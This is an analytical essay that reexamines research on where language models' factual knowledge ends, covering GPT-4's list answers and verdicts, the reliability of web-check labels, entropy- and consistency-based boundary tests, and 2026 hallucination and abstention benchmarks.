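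Wen and colleagues illustrate each category with a real case. Sand Island Light is an unqualified answer because GPT-4 listed it among lighthouses on Atlantic islands but, when asked where it is, placed it off the coast of Alabama. Portsmouth Harbor Light, from the same list, is an inaccurate evaluation because GPT-4 accepted it and the web check did not. Malabo, which GPT-4 left off its list of capitals, is a hidden correct answer. Rome, which LLaMA added to that list, is an unexpected wrong evaluation.

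### What GPT-4 got wrong in its own lists

The test covered the last quarter of each of GPT-4's lists, where Wen and colleagues assume its confidence is low. The table shows the percentage of answers in each group that received each pair of verdicts.

| Web check | GPT-4's verdict | GPT-4's own answers | LLaMA's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 47.77 | 37.54 |
| Correct | Incorrect | 9.30 | 23.97 |
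| Correct | Unverifiable | 2.78 | 13.61 |
| Incorrect | Correct | 8.37 | 9.53 |
| Incorrect | Incorrect | 20.98 | 0.04 |
| Incorrect | Unverifiable | 2.25 | 11.31 |
| Unverifiable | Correct | 3.73 | 0.83 |
| Unverifiable | Incorrect | 3.30 | 3.18 |
| Unverifiable | Unverifiable | 1.52 | 0.00 |

GPT-4's own answers were unqualified in 40.15 per cent of cases. This total includes 31.60 per cent that the web check marked incorrect and 8.55 per cent that it could not confirm or refute, some of which may be true.

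At least one answer failed on 82.90 per cent of the questions, which is fewer than one would expect if errors were spread at random. With 13 answers per question and a 40.15 per cent chance that each one fails, all 13 would pass on about 0.1 per cent of questions (0.5985 to the power of 13), so more than 99 per cent would have a failed answer. Some lists were shorter than average, but a question would have a 17 per cent chance of passing only if its last quarter contained as few as three or four answers.

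The errors therefore cluster by question, probably because some questions have far more correct answers than GPT-4 needed, while others have too few. There are probably fewer than 67 capitals with more than two official languages, so GPT-4 was bound to make mistakes when it listed 67. The web check may add to the clustering if it applies vague conditions strictly to every answer to one question and loosely to every answer to another. Because of this clustering, someone who finds one bad entry near the end of a list has good reason to check its neighbours. Clustering also means the roughly 12,400 answers provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones would.

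Wen and colleagues give the share of inaccurate evaluations as 28.47 per cent in their results and 28.77 per cent in their introduction. The six rows of their table in which the verdicts differ add up to 29.73 per cent. By any of these figures, GPT-4 agreed with the web check about 70 per cent of the time, compared with the 60 per cent it would have reached by calling every answer correct.

These disagreements are of two kinds. In 17.67 per cent of cases, one model labelled the answer "correct" and the other labelled it "incorrect". In another 12.06 per cent, one of them labelled it "unverifiable". If GPT-4 labels a true answer "unverifiable", it reports a gap in its knowledge, which is a much smaller fault than labelling the answer "incorrect".

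GPT-4's verdicts are still useful as a filter. If a user has GPT-4 check each answer in the last quarter of a list and keeps only those it labels correct, the share of correct answers rises from 60 to 80 per cent. The rest are wrong or unverifiable, and the filter removes a fifth of the correct answers. If there are 13 answers, of which about eight are correct, the user would keep about eight answers, of which six are correct.

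### What GPT-4 made of LLaMA's answers

Wen and colleagues report that 75.12 per cent of the answers LLaMA supplied were hidden correct answers and that GPT-4 misjudged 62.43 per cent of them. These figures would be remarkable if they covered everything LLaMA wrote. LLaMA-2-13B would then be right three-quarters of the time on answers that GPT-4 had missed, and GPT-4 would judge those answers less accurately than chance.

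The table, however, probably covers only answers already classed as beyond GPT-4's knowledge boundary. For LLaMA's answers, the category definitions exclude two combinations: wrong answers that GPT-4 correctly rejected, like the kiwi, and answers that both models called unverifiable. In the table, these make up only 0.04 and 0 per cent of the total, although LLaMA almost certainly gave many of the first kind. Among GPT-4's own answers, the same two rows contain 20.98 and 1.52 per cent.

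The paper's introduction supports this inference. According to it, nearly half of LLaMA's candidate answers were beyond the boundary, but in the table 99.96 per cent are. Both figures can be correct only if the table leaves out nearly all the answers that were not beyond the boundary.

If so, the percentages need to be scaled down to apply to all of LLaMA's answers. In the comparison of steering methods, 48.1 per cent of its answers were beyond the boundary. Multiplying by that share, about 36 per cent of all its answers would be hidden correct and about 30 per cent would be misjudged. These are rough estimates, because the 48.1 per cent comes from a sample of 200 questions and the table may cover a different set.

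The denominator of the 30 per cent includes many LLaMA answers that repeated GPT-4's. If about a third were repeats, as the overlap rate suggests, GPT-4 misjudged roughly 45 per cent of the new ones. That would be well above the 30 per cent it misjudged among its own late answers, so new suggestions seem harder for GPT-4 to judge.

GPT-4 accepted half of the hidden correct answers when asked about them (37.54 of the 75.12 per cent), a result that doesn't depend on the scaling. It rejected 32 per cent of them and called 18 per cent unverifiable. So at least half of these omissions are better described as failures of recall than as missing knowledge, unless GPT-4 simply tends to say yes. The table doesn't show whether it does, because it appears to leave out the wrong answers that GPT-4 rejected. For comparison, GPT-4 accepted 80 per cent of the correct answers from the last quarter of its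 own lists and 26 per cent of the incorrect ones.

GPT-4's verdict was "unverifiable" for 24.92 per cent of the answers in the table. Wen and colleagues present these as cases in which GPT-4 admits the limits of its knowledge, but also include them in the 62.43 per cent that it misjudged. Without them, the misjudged share falls to 37.51 per cent.

### How reliable is the web check?

All these figures depend on the web check being right. Eleven annotators with master's degrees reviewed Copilot's replies, checked that its sources were credible and decided whether each answer was true. Wen and colleagues describe this review only for the answers used to score the steering methods, which came from 200 questions. For GPT-4's own answers to 953 questions, Copilot may have been the only check. The paper doesn't report how often the annotators overruled Copilot or disagreed with each other.

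Errors in the web check would change GPT-4's apparent accuracy. Suppose, for simplicity, that every answer is either right or wrong, that GPT-4 judges 75 per cent of them correctly and the web check 90 per cent, and that their mistakes are unrelated. Both would be right on 67.5 per cent of answers and both wrong on 2.5 per cent, so they would agree on 70 per cent, as observed. If the web check were right only 80 per cent of the time, GPT-4 would have to be right about 83 per cent of the time to produce the same agreement.

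Shared mistakes have the opposite effect, because two models that make the same error appear to confirm each other. This is a concern here because Microsoft built Copilot on GPT-4. Searching the web should correct some of GPT-4's errors, but when the search finds little, Copilot may fall back on what GPT-4 learned in training.

The examples in the paper give some idea of how good the labels are. Wen and colleagues discuss six answers, and at least four of the labels are open to dispute:

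- Rome's only official language is Italian, so GPT-4 was right to reject it as a capital with more than two. For this to count as a wrong evaluation, the web check must have called Rome correct or unverifiable. When asked whether Latin is the official language of Rome, GPT-4 said no, it is Italian, and the paper describes this reply as wrong information.
- GPT-4 placed Portsmouth Harbor Light on New Castle Island in New Hampshire. The town of New Castle does stand on islands, where the Piscataqua River meets the Atlantic, so GPT-4 had good grounds for accepting the lighthouse.
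- Sand Island Light is in the Gulf of Mexico, which many geographers count as part of the Atlantic.
- Plantains are correct only under a loose reading of "rich in vitamin A".

The labels for raspberries and Malabo are sound. Six examples are too few to estimate an error rate, and authors usually choose clear cases to illustrate their categories, so the answers they didn't print may be harder to label.

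Careful test-makers also have to discard faulty questions. For *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) wrote 1,400 short factual questions and dropped 89, about 6 per cent, after screening for names shared by several people or things and for ambiguous answers. A list question with several conditions gives a grader more to interpret than these questions, which each ask for one fact.

### Plantains and the meaning of "rich"

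The question about vitamin A shows that the result can depend on how a vague condition is defined. Suppose a serving of plantain provides 10 per cent of the vitamin A an adult needs in a day. Plantains don't qualify as "rich" in vitamin A if that means at least 20 per cent, but they may well qualify if it means more than most fruits provide. GPT-4's reply that they contain some vitamin A, but not much, is reasonable under either definition.

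The choice of definition affects more than one figure. Under the loose definition, plantains are a hidden correct answer, and GPT-4's rejection of them is also an unexpected wrong evaluation. Under the strict definition, LLaMA was wrong to list plantains and GPT-4 was right to reject them, so they drop out of the results. A lenient web check therefore makes LLaMA look more helpful and GPT-4 look worse at judging LLaMA's answers. It also makes GPT-4's own lists look better, because it counts unqualified answers as correct.

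Some of the 23.97 per cent of LLaMA's answers that passed the web check but that GPT-4 rejected may be disagreements of this kind. GPT-4 could know exactly how much vitamin A a plantain contains and still be marked wrong.

Other questions in the data have the same weakness. One asks for "famous" lighthouses, another for fruits that are sources of "healthy fats", and a third for writers whose work "focuses on" social reform. A better question would state a threshold and a source, such as at least 100 micrograms of vitamin A per 100 grams in a named food database, so that anyone repeating the check would get the same label. The question about Australian animals should also define "unique to", so the grader knows whether to count zoos and introduced populations.

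### Searching for the boundary with reinforcement learning

Newer methods avoid some of these problems by looking for the boundary without checking the web. Knowledge Boundary Discovery (Wang and Lu, 2026) trains a program to find questions that a model answers confidently and questions that it doesn't.

The program works in rounds. An open model with 9 billion parameters, GLM-4-9B, writes a question, and the model under test answers it. The program calculates the entropy of the answer from the token probabilities and rewards itself for any change since the previous question:

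reward = |entropy of the previous answer − entropy of this answer|

Over many rounds, the program learns which questions earn the most reward. It also keeps estimating whether each question lies inside the boundary, which is more likely when the entropy is lower. Wang and Lu place questions with an entropy of 40 or less inside the boundary and those with 170 or more beyond it. They chose these cut-offs because more than 2,000 answers formed two groups, with only about 20 per cent in between.

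They also tested whether entropy could separate answerable from unanswerable questions in three existing datasets. They scored each method by averaging accuracy on the answerable questions and the share of unanswerable questions it identified. Entropy scored between 67 and 70 per cent, compared with 62 or 63 for the best alternative on each dataset.

But the questions found beyond the boundary are open-ended, not about obscure facts. Many different answers would be acceptable for "Are there limits to human creativity?" or "What challenges might future telemedicine face?", so, as with list questions, high entropy may have little to do with a lack of knowledge. Answer length probably also raises the score. Even with a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, the entropy of a single token can't exceed 17 bits, so the creativity question's score of 211 must be a total over many tokens. A long answer can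 therefore score high even if the model was fairly sure of each word.

Low entropy doesn't prove that the model knows the answer either. For example, the method places the question "What treaty ended the Russo-Persian War?" inside the boundary. Russia and Persia fought several wars that ended with different treaties, so a confident answer is a guess about which war is meant.

The method was also tested only on open models with 6 or 7 billion parameters. It doesn't need access to their weights, but it does need their token probabilities, so it won't work as it stands on a closed model that returns only text.

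### Questions that one model always answers the same way

Knowledge-Boundary Fingerprinting (KBF) needs only text from a closed model and tests whether the model repeats its answers. Fang, Feng and colleagues designed it in *KBF* (2026) to catch resellers who charge for an expensive model and secretly supply a cheaper one. It finds questions that the genuine model answers in a stable and unusual way, then checks whether the reseller's model gives the same answers.

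The procedure has five steps:

1. The closed model proposes specialist facts with numerical answers, such as boiling points, drug half-lives and chromosome counts. A program turns each into a short question, for example about the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane.
2. The program asks the closed model each question again under different settings, including a higher temperature, and keeps it only if the answers agree. For boiling points, they may differ by up to 3°C. For chromosome counts, they must match exactly.
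3. An open model, Qwen3.5-9B, answers the same questions, and the program drops those on which it agrees with the closed model. Fang and colleagues treat this step as optional.
4. The program asks the closed model the remaining questions once more to measure how often it contradicts itself.
5. The reseller's model answers the questions. If it differs from the stored answers significantly more often than the closed model's own inconsistency can explain, the program flags it.

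The program kept 224 questions for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the model contradicted its stored answers on three of them (1.3 per cent). Allowing for chance, its true rate of contradiction could be as high as about 4.4 per cent, or about ten questions. One reseller's version differed from the stored answers on about 30 questions (13.4 per cent), so the program flagged it. This doesn't prove fraud, since a reseller might run the genuine model with unusual settings.

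Across 16 models, KBF detected all 155 substitutions in which a model was replaced with another from the same or a lower price tier, and it raised no false alarms. In September 2026, Fang and colleagues created new questions for 28 models, including GPT-6 Astra, and again found no false alarms. An audit of Astra cost about $0.67, excluding the cost of finding the questions.

KBF's "boundary" has little to do with truth, because the program keeps a wrong answer if the model repeats it. That makes KBF unsuitable as a direct test of what a model doesn't know, but its measurements are still informative. Fang and colleagues divided questions into three groups for each of four models and asked them again:

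| Type of question | Model repeats its own answer | Other models give that answer |
|---|---|---|
| Common facts | Nearly always | 78–96% |
| Facts near the boundary | 84–93% | 44–79% |
| Facts beyond the boundary | 39–45% | Less often than the model itself |

When a model gives the same numerical answer less than half the time, it almost certainly hasn't learned the fact well. Stable answers still need an outside check, because some of them are wrong. Repeating each question, as KBF does, and checking the answers against a reliable database would separate facts the model has learned from facts it has wrong and facts it is guessing.

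Wen and colleagues' results depend on a single verdict from GPT-4 about each answer, so some of the disagreements with the web check might have disappeared if they had asked GPT-4 again. We can't estimate how many from the figures in the table above, because GPT-4 is more likely to repeat a yes-or-no verdict than a number.

The results also suggest that a weaker model can add only a limited amount to a stronger one. The six flagship models gave a different answer to only 17 to 21 per cent of the questions for GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model that answered them consistently. GPT-4.1 nano gave a different answer to 72 to 79 per cent of the flagship models' own questions. So the stronger models already give most of the answers that the weak one gives consistently, and some of the remaining differences must be the weak model's mistakes.

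This fits the finding that GPT-4 accepted half of LLaMA's hidden correct answers, since it had only failed to list them. KBF could not have found such omissions, because the closed model proposes every fact in it. Finding them requires another source of names, such as LLaMA.

### Factual recall and abstention in the models of 2026

Wen and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo, which is now several generations old, so their figures are weak evidence of how often a current model is wrong or whether it responds "I don't know" when it lacks the answer. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a newer test, measures both on about 6,000 factual questions.

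Artificial Analysis (2025), the company behind the test, reports three figures. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model gets right. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly instead of declining. The index adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer, and leaves the score unchanged when the model declines. It ranges from −100 to 100.

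If a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, answers 45 wrongly and declines 15, its accuracy is 40 per cent, its hallucination rate is 45/60, or 75 per cent, and its index is −5. If it had declined the 45 questions it got wrong, its index would be 40.

When the test came out in November 2025, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39 per cent. In late April 2026, GPT-5.5 led Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, a page of current results, with 57 per cent. In early September, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led it with 67 per cent. In the table, figures marked "about" are calculated from the other two.

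| Model and setting | Date | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | November 2025 | 39% | 81% | about −10 |
| Grok 4 | November 2025 | 39% | 64% | about 0 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | April 2026 | 57% | about 86% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | September 2026 | 67% | about 73% | 43 |

Models have learned or can recall many more facts than they could a year ago, but they still often give a wrong answer instead of saying that they don't know. Claude Fable 5.1 gave a wrong answer to about 24 per cent of all questions and declined only about 9 per cent. GPT-6 Astra does better. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that, at its highest setting, Astra gave a wrong answer to 51 per cent of the questions it didn't get right (its hallucination rate), compared with 92 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy.

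A low hallucination rate isn't enough to make a model useful, because a model that knows little can achieve one by declining to answer nearly every question it would get wrong. The lowest rate in September was 1 per cent, for MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters.

Declining to answer doesn't always show ignorance either. In Li's test of 201 models on questions at seven levels of obscurity, refusals by heavily safety-trained models could hide tens of percentage points of knowledge, so the results for those models are minimum estimates. This is another reason to treat GPT-4's "unverifiable" verdicts as a separate category rather than as errors.

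Li also found that knowledge of rare facts grows with a model's size. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the total number of parameters predicted knowledge better than the number in use. A large open model of this type may therefore hold more rare facts than the compute needed to run it suggests, which is useful when choosing a model to search for missing answers.

How a tester asks about an answer can also affect the result. In *PhantomBench* (2026), open models wrongly said that invented terms existed 16.2 per cent of the time when asked directly, but made up a meaning 33.4 per cent of the time when asked what such a term meant. Wen and colleagues ask whether an answer belongs to a group, which presupposes that the thing exists. For an invented lizard, it may be better to ask first whether there is such an animal.

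Among the open models, Gemma 3 invented or confirmed something in 73.3 per cent of cases across the benchmark, and Llama 3.1 8B did so in 7.3 per cent. But models that often declined to answer questions about invented terms also tended to decline questions about real ones, so a cautious open model might reject an obscure real marsupial along with the invented lizard.

Software provides a stricter test of invented names, because an official register shows whether a package (a downloadable bundle of code) exists. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) asked five models for code and checked the packages they named. The share that didn't exist ranged from 3.63 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.02 per cent for GPT-5.4 mini. In an earlier study, the lowest share from 2024 was 3.59 per cent, for GPT-4 Turbo.

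On this task, none of the five models did better than the one Wen and colleagues tested. Most of the five were mid-priced, and the strongest models of 2026 might do better. GPT-5.4 mini refused 31.51 per cent of the requests. This reduced the share of its replies that contained an invented package, but not the share of the packages it named that were invented.

These tests use requests for code or questions with one answer, so they don't measure how often a current model would put a wrong animal in a list of fifty. A model that is better at declining single questions might also stop a list sooner, but it would have to recognise that it had run out of correct answers even though the user had asked for more.
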